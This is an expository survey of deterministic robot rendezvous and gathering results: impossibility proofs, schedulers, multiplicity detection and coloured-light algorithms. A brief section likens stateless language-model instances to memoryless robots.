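# Can identical memoryless agents coordinate without communicating? From the robot rendezvous theorem to copies of one language model

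## What does it mean for agents to be identical, memoryless and silent?

Distributed computing studies how several machines can complete a task together with no central machine in charge. Much of the field assumes that the machines can send each other messages. In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Ichiro Suzuki and Masafumi Yamashita asked what remains possible without messages. *Cooperative Control Algorithms for Anonymous Mobile Robots* (Suzuki and Yamashita, 1993) described robots that move on a plane and can see one another but have no radio, so they "communicate" (the quotation marks are the paper's) only by moving. *Distributed Anonymous Mobile Robots* (Suzuki and Yamashita, 1999) then gave the model the form that later work starts from.

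The 1999 paper opens with a schoolteacher who wants 100 children to stand in a circle. The teacher could draw the circle on the ground or assign each child a place. Without either, the children may still form a decent circle if each one keeps adjusting to the others. The model is used to study exactly what a group can achieve this way. The smallest such task is *rendezvous*, in which two robots must reach one point, not fixed in advance, in finite time and stay there. (With more robots, the task is called gathering.) Suzuki and Yamashita proved that no deterministic, memoryless program guarantees even rendezvous unless the two robots always act in step.

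### The robots

A robot in this model is a single point. Two robots can occupy the same spot without colliding, and a move takes negligible time.

The robots are *anonymous*, meaning that they do not know their own identifiers, they all run the same algorithm, and nobody can tell them apart by appearance. Anonymity rules out a program that begins "if you are robot 1". But anonymous robots still stand in different places, so they can receive different inputs and do different things.

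They are also *disoriented*. Each robot has its own coordinate system, and the robots need not agree on the origin, the direction of the x-axis or the unit of length. An instruction such as "go to (0, 0)" is useless because it can send each robot to a different place. In the 1999 model, the robots agree only on which way is counterclockwise. Défago, Heriban and colleagues (2019) remove this assumption too in *Using Model Checking to Formally Verify Rendezvous Algorithms for Robots with Lights*.

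Suzuki and Yamashita at first gave their robots unlimited memory and treated the *oblivious* robot, which decides only from what it currently observes, as a special case. Obliviousness has a practical advantage because a robot that misreads a sensor once, or is knocked off course, carries no corrupted record into its next decision.

A robot with memory can read a message in another robot's movements. *Distributed Coordination of a Set of Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Flocchini, Prencipe and colleagues, 2000) points out that oblivious, or memoryless, robots lose this means of communication, because an observer that does not remember another robot's earlier position cannot tell that it moved. Oblivious robots can get information only from current positions. Two disoriented robots get almost no information even from these, which Défago and colleagues reduce to whether the robots have met.

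### One cycle with actual coordinates

A robot acts in *look-compute-move cycles*. In each cycle, it takes a *snapshot* of the robots' positions in its own coordinates, computes a destination from the snapshot, and moves there.

In the 1999 paper the algorithm is a function $\psi$ that takes everything the robot has observed so far and returns a point. For an oblivious robot only the latest observation matters. With two robots, and each robot placing itself at its own origin, the snapshot shrinks to a single pair of numbers $q$, the position of the other robot. The whole algorithm is then a function from the plane to the plane,

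$$\psi : \mathbb{R}^2 \to \mathbb{R}^2, \qquad \text{destination} = \psi(q).$$

On a map that neither robot has, marked in metres with east to the right, robot A stands at (2, 1) and robot B at (8, 1). A's private x-axis points east and its unit is 2 metres. B's x-axis points north, which makes its y-axis point west, and its unit is 3 metres. Both robots run the midpoint rule, $\psi(q) = q/2$.

| Phase | Robot A | Robot B |
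|---|---|---|
| Look | B is 6 m east, so $q = (3, 0)$ | A is 6 m west, so $q = (0, 2)$ |
| Compute | $\psi(q) = (1.5, 0)$ | $\psi(q) = (0, 1)$ |
| Move | 3 m east, to (5, 1) on the map | 3 m west, to (5, 1) on the map |

The robots computed different numbers and arrived at the same place. The midpoint is useful because it is the same physical point whichever coordinates a robot happens to use. (The example lets a robot cover any distance in one move. The 1999 model caps a move at one private unit, which slows the robots down without changing the idea.)

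The midpoint rule is one of a small family of rules that send a robot to a point on the line through the two robots. Wada, Masuzawa and Sudo (2026), in *Rendezvous under Variable Disorientation*, write this destination as $(1-\lambda)$ times the robot's own position plus $\lambda$ times the other's. Since a robot sits at its own origin, the destination is $\psi(q) = \lambda q$, where $q$ is the other robot's position. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives Stay, $\lambda = 1/2$ gives Midpoint, and $\lambda = 1$ gives Other, which sends the robot to the other's position.

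### Who acts, and when

In the table both robots act at once, but the general model doesn't require this. An imagined adversary, the *scheduler*, chooses which robots act and when, and an algorithm solves a task only if it succeeds whatever the scheduler chooses, not just on average. The only restriction is that the scheduler must be *fair*, meaning that every robot acts infinitely often, so it cannot leave a robot inactive forever.

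Under a *fully synchronous* scheduler, all robots act in every round. Midpoint succeeds in one round, as in the table. Other fails because A walks to (8, 1) while B walks to (2, 1), and they keep swapping places every round.

Suzuki and Yamashita assumed a *semi-synchronous* scheduler, which picks any non-empty subset of the robots in each round. Each chosen robot completes one whole cycle, and the cycle is *atomic*, meaning that no other robot looks or moves partway through it. If the scheduler activates A and B in turn, Midpoint shrinks the distance from 6 metres to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75, but never to zero, while Other succeeds in one round. Each rule therefore works on the schedule that defeats the other rule, and neither robot can observe which schedule it is on. *Hardwired Pattern Formation by Mobile Robots with Common Unit Distance* (2026) accordingly treats rendezvous as the task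 that separates fully synchronous robots from all weaker kinds.

The *asynchronous* scheduler also breaks up the cycle itself. Each phase takes an unpredictable but finite time, and other robots can act between phases. Flocchini and colleagues adopted this version and noted that a robot can move on the basis of a situation that no longer holds. Its snapshot is then *stale*. In the running example, suppose A looks, settles on (5, 1) and then pauses. Meanwhile, B completes two midpoint cycles, going first to (5, 1) and then, since A has not moved, to (3.5, 1). A then carries out its old plan and walks to (5, 1), so the two robots have passed each other.

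### Symmetry as equal views

If B instead starts with its x-axis pointing west and uses A's unit of 2 metres, each robot sees the other at (3, 0). A deterministic function always returns the same output for the same input, so the robots compute the same pair of numbers whatever algorithm they share.

Suppose the algorithm returns (1, 1). A goes 2 metres east and 2 north, to (4, 3). B's axes point the opposite way, so B goes 2 metres west and 2 south, to (6, −1). Each robot is still the image of the other under a half turn about (5, 1), so their next snapshots are again identical. This continues indefinitely if they keep acting at the same time. They meet on the first move only if the algorithm returns (1.5, 0), the midpoint.

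Suzuki and Yamashita make this precise with the notion of a *view*. A robot's view records how it sees every other robot and how each of them sees it, then the same for each of their views, and so on without end. If two robots each sit at their own origin, their views are equal exactly when their snapshots are equal. Robots that have equal views and always act at the same time make symmetric moves forever. The 1999 paper illustrates this with four robots on the corners of a square, each of which sees the next robot at (1, 0). If they act in step, they can only form another square, possibly one shrunk to a point. Aspnes (2026), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, includes the idea in the definition of anonymity: "Any two robots that see the same view take the same action."

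In the first example, A and B had different snapshots, (3, 0) and (0, 2), and a clever program could sometimes exploit such a difference. But the designer does not choose the coordinates, so the program must also work when they give both robots the same snapshot. Wada and colleagues study a harsher setting in which the adversary may rotate, reflect and rescale each robot's coordinates at every look. The adversary can then show each robot the other one at (0, 1) every time.

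In a brief remark in their 1993 paper, Suzuki and Yamashita describe the extreme case, "clones" that remain indistinguishable forever. Two robots are clones if they share a coordinate system, their clocks always show the same value, and they start at the same position at the same time. Anonymous robots need not be this alike. Clones receive the same input at every step, so a deterministic algorithm can never separate them. Suzuki and Yamashita assume in the rest of the paper that no clones exist, which is sensible because several of their algorithms begin by moving robots that share a point to different points.

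### Matching tasks and splitting tasks

Whether clones are a nuisance depends on what one wants from them. They have met before they start, and nothing can make them part.

A *matching task* succeeds only if the agents choose the same action. For example, two drivers approaching each other on an unmarked road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. A *splitting task* succeeds only if the agents choose different actions. When a phone call drops, one person should redial and the other should wait. If both redial, they both get a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody calls.

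Two copies of a deterministic driving program, given the same view of the road, keep to the same side without communicating, so being identical helps them. It hurts when a phone call drops and one side should redial while the other waits, because two copies of a deterministic phone program will both redial or both wait. Computer scientists call the second problem *leader election*, in which exactly one machine must declare itself leader. Aspnes retells a result that Dana Angluin published in 1980 about identical machines connected in a ring. If the machines run in step, they receive the same messages and update in the same way, so if one declares itself leader, they "all put on the crown at the same time". The argument assumes that the machines are deterministic, since machines that flip their own coins can end up in different states.

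Rendezvous is a matching task, because the robots must end up choosing the same point on the map. Matching outputs from the program do not ensure this, since two robots that both follow Other have the same instruction and swap places. When only one robot acts at a time, the pair meets by one robot moving while the other stays where it is, which looks much like the dropped call. This matching task therefore contains a splitting problem, which causes much of the trouble that semi-synchronous robots have.

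In practice, agents can also fail at one kind of task by doing what the other kind requires. *Theory of Scene* (2026) compared coordination methods for identical language-model agents. Agents that acted only on a shared observation picked the same target when they should have divided the targets among themselves. Agents that first tried to predict one another split up when the task required them to share a target.

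### The language-model counterpart

A language model is a program trained to continue text, and a single call to it roughly resembles one robot cycle. The call maps a prompt $x$ to a probability distribution $p(y \mid x)$ over possible outputs $y$, and the software that runs the model normally draws one output from it. The model keeps nothing from the call unless an outside system stores it. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide to its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default. The developer either sends the full conversation again with each request or uses an optional feature that stores it on Anthropic's side for a short time. OpenAI also documents each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". Each run of a model is an *instance*, and two instances are *copies* if they have the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the same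 instructions. The existing set-up most similar to the oblivious robots is probably the one in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), where each "particle" in a simulated lattice is a language model that receives a fresh query at every update. The query shows the particle's own state and its neighbours' states, and the particle has no identifier and no record of earlier updates. Unlike the robots, two copies with the same prompt can answer differently, because each output is drawn from a distribution.

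The question is what identical, memoryless and silent agents can be sure of achieving together, and what is the least we must add for them to achieve the rest. Mathematicians have worked out much of the answer for robots on a plane. It is less clear how much of that answer holds for copies of one language model.

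## Why can two memoryless robots never be sure of meeting?

Midpoint fails when the robots take turns, and Other fails when they act at the same time. Ruling out every program requires a general theorem, because a cleverer program could use the distance or direction to the other robot, or leave the line between them. Suzuki and Yamashita announced such a theorem in 1993 and proved it in 1999. It states that no deterministic oblivious algorithm solves rendezvous for two disoriented robots under a fair semi-synchronous scheduler.

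The designer first commits to a function $\psi$. The adversary, who knows $\psi$, then chooses where the robots start, how their axes point and which robots act in each round. For every $\psi$, at least one combination of the adversary's choices keeps the robots apart forever.

The robots can still meet most of the time. Suppose that in each round the scheduler activates A alone, B alone or both, with equal probability. With Midpoint, the robots meet the first time both act, so the chance that they are still apart after 20 rounds is $(2/3)^{20}$, or about 0.03%.

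### The proof

The adversary gives both robots the same unit of length and turns B's axes 180 degrees from A's. Let the map use A's axes and unit, and let $a$ and $b$ be the robots' positions on it. Their separation, $q = b - a$, is not zero.

A sees B at $q$. On the map, A lies at $-q$ from B, but B's axes point the other way, so B also sees A at $q$. Both robots therefore compute the same move, $w = \psi(q)$. A carries it out as $+w$ on the map and B carries it out as $-w$. The new separation depends on who acts:

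$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{both act:} \quad & (b - w) - (a + w) = q - 2w \\
\text{only A acts:} \quad & b - (a + w) = q - w \\
\text{only B acts:} \quad & (b - w) - a = q - w
\end{aligned}
$$

The robots meet only if $w = q/2$ when both act, or $w = q$ when only one acts. Since $q$ is not zero, $w$ cannot equal both $q/2$ and $q$. The scheduler can therefore always prevent a meeting by activating one robot if $w = q/2$ and both robots otherwise.

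After the round, the separation is a new nonzero $q'$. Neither robot's axes have turned, so A sees B at $q'$ and B sees A at $q'$, and the same argument applies to the next round, whichever robots just acted. The four robots on a square kept equal views only as long as they moved simultaneously, but two robots keep them even when one moves alone, because a half turn about the midpoint of any two points swaps them. Repeating the safe choice therefore keeps the robots apart forever.

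The schedule must also be fair, meaning that each robot acts infinitely often. The scheduler can ensure this by alternating between the two robots whenever it activates only one. Neither robot then misses two rounds in a row.

The argument uses every assumption. Anonymity and determinism give both robots the same $w$. Obliviousness makes $w$ depend on $q$ alone, whereas a robot that remembered its last move might respond differently from its partner. Disorientation permits the half turn, and semi-synchrony lets the scheduler decide who acts. Courtieu, Rieg and colleagues (2014), in *Impossibility of Gathering, a Certification*, remark that weakening any of the initial hypotheses makes the task solvable, and give anonymity, obliviousness and the lack of a sense of direction as examples. This does not hold for every weakening. The robots in the proof share a unit of length and agree on which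 way is counterclockwise, since a half turn changes neither, and they still cannot be sure of meeting.

The scheduler also never has to stop a robot partway through a move, so perfectly reliable motors would not help. The asynchronous model would not help either, because its scheduler can run whole cycles without interruption and so reproduce the same bad schedule.

Suzuki and Yamashita give a longer proof that also shows what a working algorithm would need. They leave the coordinate systems open at first and look at the last step before a meeting. If both robots were about to arrive at a new point, the scheduler holds one of them back. If one robot was about to move onto an inactive partner, the scheduler activates the partner too, which prevents the meeting unless the algorithm keeps the partner where it is. Any working algorithm must therefore reach a configuration in which, with both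 robots active, one moves and the other waits, just as one caller must ring back and the other wait after a dropped phone call. Suzuki and Yamashita then turn the moving robot's axes so that it sees exactly what the waiting robot sees, and both robots wait forever.

### Three rules from a distance of 8

Robots A and B start at 0 and 8 on a line, with the same unit of length but axes pointing in opposite directions. For each of three rules, the table shows a schedule that keeps them from meeting.

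| Rule | Who acts | Distance after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | A, B, A, B, and so on | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, … |
| Other | Both, every time | 8, 8, 8, 8, … |
| Midpoint above distance 1, Other at 1 or below | A, B, A, then both every time | 4, 2, 1, 1, … |

Under Midpoint, if the robots take turns and A goes first, A moves from 0 to 4 to 5 to 5.25, and B moves from 8 to 6 to 5.5. They close in on 5⅓, but neither ever reaches it. If B had gone first, they would have closed in on 2⅔, so the point they approach depends on the order of moves as well as the starting positions.

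The third rule uses Midpoint at long range and Other at short range. Midpoint brings the robots to distance 1, and if they kept alternating, the next one to move would land on its partner. But the scheduler then starts activating both at once, so they keep swapping places and never meet. Under the reverse rule, with Other at long range and Midpoint at short range, the robots swap at distance 8 from the start. Adding more thresholds doesn't help, because a deterministic program still makes only one move for each snapshot, and the scheduler needs only one way to counter that move.

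The same calculation works for any rule that sends a robot a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its partner. In one round the distance shrinks or grows by the factor

$$|1 - 2\lambda| \ \text{ if both act}, \qquad |1 - \lambda| \ \text{ if one acts}.$$

The first factor is zero only at $\lambda = 1/2$ and the second only at $\lambda = 1$. For any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, both factors are below 1, so the robots get steadily closer on every fair schedule. This agrees with the 1993 paper, in which Suzuki and Yamashita divide the vector to the farthest robot by a constant $b$ and find that the robots converge exactly when $b > 1$.

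Moving 2/3 of the way toward the other robot cuts the distance between them to a third in every round, whether one robot moves or both do. No fixed fraction can guarantee a faster approach, but with this one the robots never meet under any schedule.

### Symmetry is only half of the obstacle

It is tempting to blame the theorem on symmetry alone, but Midpoint still works under full synchrony, as Suzuki and Yamashita note in a footnote, and there the robots remain half-turn images of each other to the end. A half turn leaves one point of the plane where it was, namely the midpoint, and the robots can meet there without either of them doing anything different from the other. (A background passage in Courtieu, Rieg and colleagues (2016), in *Certified Universal Gathering in R^2 for Oblivious Mobile Robots*, extends the two-robot impossibility to full synchrony, which this one-round solution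 contradicts.)

Strict alternation is harmless too, because the schedule has already settled who moves and who waits.

The robots can't be sure of meeting because the same snapshot $q$ requires different moves: $q/2$ if the partner is also acting, and $q$ if the partner is idle. Wada and colleagues use this conflict when they work out how many colours of light a pair of robots needs.

Removing either part of the obstacle is enough to guarantee a meeting. Full synchrony removes the doubt about the partner. A shared sense of north removes the symmetry. In Aspnes's version, the robots gather at whichever starting position is farther north, or farther west if the two are level, so one robot waits while the other comes to it. This works on any fair schedule.

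### Getting close is not meeting

Suzuki and Yamashita treat approaching and meeting as separate problems. In the *convergence* problem, the robots' positions only have to tend to a single point over time. In the *formation* problem, the robots must all reach one point in finitely many steps and stay there. For two robots, Midpoint solves convergence but not formation.

In practice the difference can look small. If the robots start 8 metres apart and take turns moving to the midpoint, they are less than a millimetre apart after 13 moves. Aspnes gives a bound for a harsher setting, in which the adversary may stop a robot once it has covered a minimum distance $\delta$. To bring two robots from distance $D$ to within $\varepsilon$ of each other, Midpoint needs on the order of $D/\delta + \ln(\delta/\varepsilon)$ rounds. The first term covers the rounds when the robots are far apart and the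 adversary can limit each move to $\delta$, and the second covers the halving at the end.

The theorem also assumes that the robots are points and can pass through each other. Prencipe, in *On the Feasibility of Gathering by Autonomous Mobile Robots*, notes that the two-robot task becomes trivial if robots can collide, because they can walk towards each other until they bump. The theorem is therefore no great obstacle for two physical machines that only need to end up side by side.

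The robots' inability to be sure of meeting matters more when almost meeting has no value. Two robots at exactly the same point can use it as the origin of a shared coordinate system, but if they are even slightly apart, they still have different origins and cannot be sure of closing the gap.

The robots also can't approach each other in the limit when their options are discrete. Suppose they can stand only on the numbered squares of a strip and start on neighbouring squares, a separation of 1. With opposed axes, a round in which both act changes the separation by an even number, $2w$, so it stays odd and never reaches zero. The robots therefore fail even under full synchrony. They can meet only if one moves and the other waits, which is purely a splitting task.

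### Why a third robot helps

Défago and colleagues observe that two robots have more trouble gathering than a larger group does, because every arrangement of two robots is symmetric. Three robots form a triangle, and each robot can use the triangle's shape to decide what to do.

Suzuki and Yamashita proved in 1999 that three or more oblivious robots can gather if they all start on different points. Their plan is to create exactly one point that holds two or more robots and then send everyone else to it, taking care not to create a second such point on the way. Aspnes describes a later and simpler set of rules for three robots, due to Agmon and Peleg. Each robot looks at the current positions and heads for a goal:

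1. If two robots share a point, the goal is that point.
2. If the robots stand in a line, the goal is the middle robot.
3. If they form a triangle with an angle of 90 degrees or more, the goal is the corner with that angle.
4. In any other triangle, the goal is the point where the three angle bisectors cross.

An equilateral triangle is the most symmetric start, and there all three robots aim for the centre. If the scheduler activates all of them, they meet. If it activates two, those two share the centre and the third follows by rule 1. If it activates one, that robot stands at the centre and forms an angle of 120 degrees with the other two, so by rule 3 it waits and they come to it. (The run assumes that each robot completes its move. The full proof also deals with interrupted moves, and the rules still work if one of the three robots breaks down and stops moving.)

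The single activation makes the difference. When the scheduler moves one robot out of three, it changes the shape of the triangle, and all three robots can see the change on their next look. With only two robots, moving one still leaves just two points, so the new arrangement shows no trace of the scheduler's uneven treatment.

Larger groups also have the advantage that, unless all the robots stand on one line, exactly one point minimises the total distance to them. This point, called the *geometric median*, stays in the same place when some robots walk towards it and others stand still. Aspnes presents an idea of Bramas and Tixeuil in which all the robots walk to this point, so the schedule no longer matters, but the geometric median is hard to compute exactly. The idea fails with two robots because every point on the segment between them gives the same total distance. The midpoint is the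 natural choice, but it shifts when only one robot moves.

### Seeing that two robots share a point

The first of the three-robot rules assumes that a robot can tell when a point holds more than one robot. Without this ability, two point robots in the same place could look like one. Computer scientists call it *multiplicity detection*. It is weak if a robot can tell only that a point holds more than one robot, and strong if it can count them.

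Prencipe proved that without this ability, no deterministic oblivious algorithm gathers more than two robots under either the semi-synchronous or the asynchronous scheduler, even if the robots start on different points. In the proof, the scheduler holds one robot back just before the round in which all of them would meet. The group then occupies two points, and every robot sees what appears to be a single partner, as it would in a pair.

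Suppose two robots, R1 and R2, stand together with the same axes, and a third, R3, stands at another point with its axes reversed. Each sees one other robot at the same position in its own coordinates, so all three would make the same move. If the algorithm sends a robot anywhere except to the other occupied point, the scheduler moves the pair and the single robot in turn, and they never meet. If it sends a robot to the other point, the scheduler moves one robot at a time. R1 goes to R3, then R3 goes to R2, then R2 goes to R1. The pair and the single robot have now traded places, and the scheduler can repeat this forever. Prencipe deals separately with the case in which the robot with reversed axes starts in the larger group.

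Only one robot moves at a time in that swap, which suggests that activating robots one at a time would still not guarantee that they meet. *Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering* (2016) proved this for three or more robots that act in a fixed cyclic order, when some are allowed to start at the same point. The paper also stated a strong belief that the same holds when all of them start at different points. Frei and Wada (2024), in *Brief Announcement*, showed that this is true for three robots but false for four or more. Their algorithm for the larger groups has nine phases and mainly works by creating a unique isosceles right triangle that the robots can use as a landmark. The result for four robots is surprising because, if they start at different points and move one at a time, they must at some stage occupy only three points, and three robots on three points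 cannot gather.

The positive result depends on the fixed order and the separate starting points. *Byzantine Resilience of Robot Gathering under Round-Robin Scheduling* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that if the scheduler may choose any single robot each time, more than two robots can gather if and only if they have weak detection.

### Two equal piles and the machine-checked proof

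Robots that can count perfectly can still fail to meet if half of them start on one point and half on another, which researchers call a *bivalent* start. If the scheduler always activates all the robots in a pile together, each pile behaves like one robot, and the group faces the same problem as two robots. Counting doesn't help because the piles are equal in size. If three robots were on one point and two on the other, the two could move to the larger pile while the three stayed where they were.

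Courtieu and colleagues proved this general version with Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Such checks are useful in this field because, as they point out in their 2016 paper, many errors in published work come from a mismatch between the model a paper claims to use and the one its proof actually uses. They mention a robot exploration algorithm whose proof overlooked some behaviours of the asynchronous scheduler, and other researchers later found a counterexample to the algorithm.

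The formal theorem states that, for every $k \geq 1$, no program can gather an even number of oblivious robots on the real line from every start under every *$k$-fair* semi-synchronous scheduler. A scheduler is $k$-fair if, between two successive activations of any robot, it activates each other robot at most $k$ times. The impossibility holds even in the strictest case, $k = 1$, where no robot can get far ahead of another. The schedule in the two-robot proof above is 1-fair.

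The checked proof needs only two schedules. The adversary may choose a new coordinate system for a robot at every activation, so it can rescale each view so that the other pile always appears at the same coordinate. The program therefore always computes the same move. If that move leads to the other pile, the adversary activates every robot in every round, and the piles swap places forever. If it leads anywhere else, the adversary activates the piles alternately, and neither ever lands on the other. In the two-robot proof above, the coordinate systems stay fixed and the program may compute a different move at each distance, so the adversary has to choose which robots to activate one round at a time. That proof gives the adversary less power over coordinates and also covers moves in the plane, while the checked proof covers groups of any even size.

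The development takes about 480 lines of definitions and statements and 430 lines of proof, not counting existing libraries. Its impossibility result does not conflict with Suzuki and Yamashita's algorithm for three or more robots, because that algorithm assumes that no two robots start at the same point.

In 2016, Courtieu and colleagues used the same framework to check a positive result in the plane. Their algorithm gathers any number of robots that can count, under a fair semi-synchronous scheduler, from any start that is not bivalent (split equally between two points). If one pile is larger than all the others, every robot goes there. Otherwise the robots draw the smallest circle that encloses the group and use the occupied points on it to choose a target, often the centre. An equal split is therefore the only start from which robots that can count cannot be sure of gathering. Two robots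 that have not yet met are always split this way, with one at each point.

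## How much memory or signalling lets the robots meet?

Two robots that remember everything they have seen can always meet, even when a semi-synchronous scheduler determines when each one acts. Suzuki and Yamashita described a method in which each robot learns what it needs from the other's movements. The same 1993 paper announced that meeting is impossible for memoryless robots under such a scheduler.

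### Walking as a message

When a robot first wakes, it turns to face its partner and takes a step of its own unit length to its right. It keeps stepping along the same straight line each time it wakes, until it has seen its partner's position change twice. It can then tell which line its partner is walking on. If the two lines cross, the robot goes to the crossing point, and if they are parallel, it goes halfway between the two starting positions.

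Suppose B starts 8 metres east of A and A wakes first. A faces east, so it steps 2 metres south. When B wakes, it sees A slightly south of due west, so B's line runs slightly west of due north. The robots meet where their two lines cross, 32 metres north of A's starting point. If both had woken in the same round, A would have walked due south and B due north, and they would have met halfway between their starting positions.

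Suzuki and Yamashita showed that two robots with unlimited memory can agree on an origin and a unit of length but not on a direction, even if their clocks are synchronized. If robot B's axes point the opposite way from robot A's and both always act at the same time, their memories stay identical, so B always chooses the direction opposite to A's. They can still meet at the midpoint, so they don't need to agree on a full coordinate system to meet.

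### Three kinds of light

The walking method stores exact positions, which no fixed number of bits can hold. Das, Flocchini and others proposed a much smaller addition in 2012, according to *Optimally Gathering Two Robots* (Heriban, Défago and Tixeuil, 2017). Each robot carries a *light*, a marker with a few possible colours. A robot can change its light's colour at the end of the compute phase, and the colour stays until the robot changes it again.

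In the original proposal, each robot has a *full light*, which both robots can see. *Rendezvous of Two Robots with Constant Memory* (Flocchini, Santoro and colleagues, 2013) splits this into two weaker kinds, which *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) still uses. An *internal light* is visible only to the robot that carries it, so it acts as a small private memory. An *external light* acts as a signal because only the partner can see it. The robot carrying it can set the colour but cannot read it back, so it forgets what it last signalled.

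### Two colours that both robots can see

Viglietta (2013), in *Rendezvous of two robots with visible bits*, gives an algorithm that needs only two colours of full light under a semi-synchronous scheduler. With the colours white and black, each robot follows four rules:

- If both lights are white, turn black and go to the midpoint.
- If yours is white and the other is black, go to the other robot.
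- If yours is black and the other is white, do nothing.
- If both are black, turn white and stay where you are.

The scheduler has only these options:

| Colours | Who acts | Result | New colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both white | Both | They meet at the midpoint | Both black |
| Both white | One | It goes halfway and the distance halves | One black, one white |
| One white, one black | White robot, or both | The white robot reaches the black one | Unchanged |
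| One white, one black | Black robot | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Both black | Both | Nobody moves | Both white |
| Both black | One | Nobody moves | One white, one black |

If the colours differ, they never change again, and the white robot walks to the black one when it is next activated, which a fair scheduler must eventually do. If the colours match and the scheduler keeps activating both robots, they meet within two rounds. The scheduler can prevent this only by activating one robot alone, which makes the colours differ.

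In the impossibility proof, the adversary relied on activating one robot without leaving any visible sign that it had acted. With lights, the robot that acts alone changes colour, and both robots can see the change and use it to decide which one should wait.

The algorithm works from any starting colours. It also works if the scheduler can stop a robot partway, as long as each move covers at least a fixed distance $\delta$ or reaches its goal. The robots then need more rounds, but the gap between them keeps shrinking until a single move can close it.

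### From four colours to two under asynchrony

The same four rules can fail under an asynchronous scheduler, because a robot may act on a colour that its partner no longer shows. Suppose A is at 0, B is at 8, and both are black.

1. Both robots look, and each decides to turn white and stay.
2. A turns white and looks again. B still shows black, so A decides to walk to 8.
3. B turns white and looks again. A is white and still at 0, so B decides to turn black and walk to the midpoint, 4.
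4. A arrives at 8 and looks again. It sees two white lights at one point, so it turns black and stays there.
5. B carries out its old plan, turning black and walking to 4.

Both robots are black again and now stand 4 apart. The scheduler can repeat this forever, halving the distance each time. In step 4 the robots are in the same place, but B leaves because of a decision it made earlier.

Das and colleagues avoided such failures with four colours, and Viglietta reduced the number to three. In the three-colour algorithm, a robot changes colour only when its partner shows the same colour. Two white robots turn black and go to the midpoint. Two black robots turn red and two red robots turn white, in both cases without moving. Both robots must therefore change colour twice more before they can plan another midpoint move, and by then they have finished the old moves. Whenever the colours differ,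 one robot waits and the other walks to it.

Viglietta also proved a limit on *colour-only* rules, in which the colours alone determine a robot's next colour and what fraction of the distance it covers. Under asynchrony, two colours are enough for such rules only if the scheduler cannot interrupt moves and the robots start in a prescribed colour. Okumura, Wada and Katayama (2017), in *Optimal Asynchronous Rendezvous for Mobile Robots with Lights*, found that two colours also work if the robots know the minimum distance $\delta$, or if looking and computing form one indivisible step.

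Heriban and colleagues then removed all these conditions by changing one rule, so that a white robot at the same point as its partner does nothing. In the example, A stays white in step 4. When B turns black and leaves for point 4, the colours differ, so B waits there and A comes to it. The robots don't need to measure distance, only to tell whether it is zero. Two colours are the minimum, because a light with one colour carries no information.

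Under asynchrony, robots that stand together may be unable to detect that they have finished, because one of them could still have an old move pending. They need to detect this if they are to start a new task after meeting. Viglietta gives a separate three-colour algorithm that lets them stop safely. It also checks whether the distance between them is zero, since no algorithm that uses only colours can ensure a safe stop.

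The later paper *Hardwired Pattern Formation by Mobile Robots with Common Unit Distance* changes three entries in Heriban and colleagues' two-colour rules so that two robots with the same unit of length stop at an exact distance from each other instead of meeting.

### Private memory is useless without something to measure

Suppose now that each robot sees only its own light, and that this internal state $s$ alone determines both the fraction $\lambda(s)$ of the way it moves to its partner and the new state $f(s)$ it enters. Flocchini and colleagues proved that such robots are not guaranteed to meet under a semi-synchronous scheduler, however many states they have.

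To see why, start both robots in the same state $s$, at a distance $d > 0$. The scheduler has two ways to give each robot one turn:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\lambda(s) = 1: \quad & \text{activate both together, and the distance stays } d \\
\lambda(s) \neq 1: \quad & \text{activate one, then the other, and the distance becomes } (1-\lambda(s))^2\, d
\end{aligned}
$$

The new distance is not zero in either case, and both robots are now in state $f(s)$. The scheduler can therefore repeat this forever, and the schedule is fair because each robot keeps getting turns. The proof works even for infinitely many states, because a robot's state depends only on how many times it has acted, so the scheduler can keep the two states equal by giving the robots equal numbers of turns.

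This proof does not apply to the six-state algorithm of Flocchini and colleagues, because its robots also measure distance, each in its own unit. They start in a prescribed state, and the scheduler cannot interrupt their moves. A robot less than one unit from its partner first backs away to one unit. Otherwise it records whether it sees its partner on the left or the right, and walks to the partner's position. If only one robot does this, they meet. If both do, they swap places, and each sees its partner on the opposite side. This shows that both moved, so each starts going to the midpoint.

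Suppose the robots have the same unit and are 4 units apart after the swap. If they act together, they meet. If they take turns, starting with A, each move halves the distance, from 4 to 2, 1, 0.5 and then 0.25. Before the last of these moves, B measures 0.5, which is less than one unit, and records this in its state. A has not yet measured less than one unit. When A next looks, it finds a distance of 0.25 and stays for good, while B walks to A. If the robots have different units, the six states also handle cases where one judges the distance too short and the other does not.

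Wada and colleagues reduced the six states to three in October 2026. Each robot computes $\lfloor \log_2 (D/u) \rfloor$, where $D$ is the distance between the robots and $u$ is its own unit of length, and uses only whether the result is odd or even. Halving the distance lowers this number by one whatever the unit, so the result switches between odd and even.

In the starting state, a robot records "odd" or "even" and walks to its partner's position. On its next turn, it compares the record with a new measurement. If they match, it goes to the midpoint and returns to the starting state. If they differ, it stays where it is.

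With a unit of 1 metre and a distance of 8 metres, the number is 3, so both robots record "odd". If only one robot acts, it reaches the other straight away. If both act, they swap places, and if both act again, they meet at the midpoint. If only A acts after the swap, it moves to the midpoint and returns to the starting state. The distance is now 4 metres and the number is 2. B has recorded "odd" but now measures "even", so it stays where it is however often the scheduler activates it. On its next turn, A walks to B. An interrupted move would not halve the distance exactly, so this algorithm also needs uninterrupted moves.

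In both algorithms, a robot learns about its partner from the distance between them, and its memory lets it notice that the distance has changed. Wada and colleagues proved that if the adversary may rescale a robot's coordinates at every look, no program using internal lights can guarantee that the robots meet under a semi-synchronous scheduler, however many colours it uses.

### Signals without memory

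Two robots that each see only the other's light can meet under a semi-synchronous scheduler without measuring distance. Flocchini and colleagues use three colours. A robot that sees white turns its own light black and moves to the midpoint. A robot that sees black turns its light red and stays put. A robot that sees red turns its light white and moves to its partner.

Suppose both robots start white and the scheduler activates A, then B, then A again. A sees that B is white, turns black and moves halfway. B sees that A is black, turns red and stays. A sees that B is red and walks to B. The order of their turns matters because B sees the colour that A has just chosen. If their memory were private instead, the scheduler could move A and then B and leave them in equal states.

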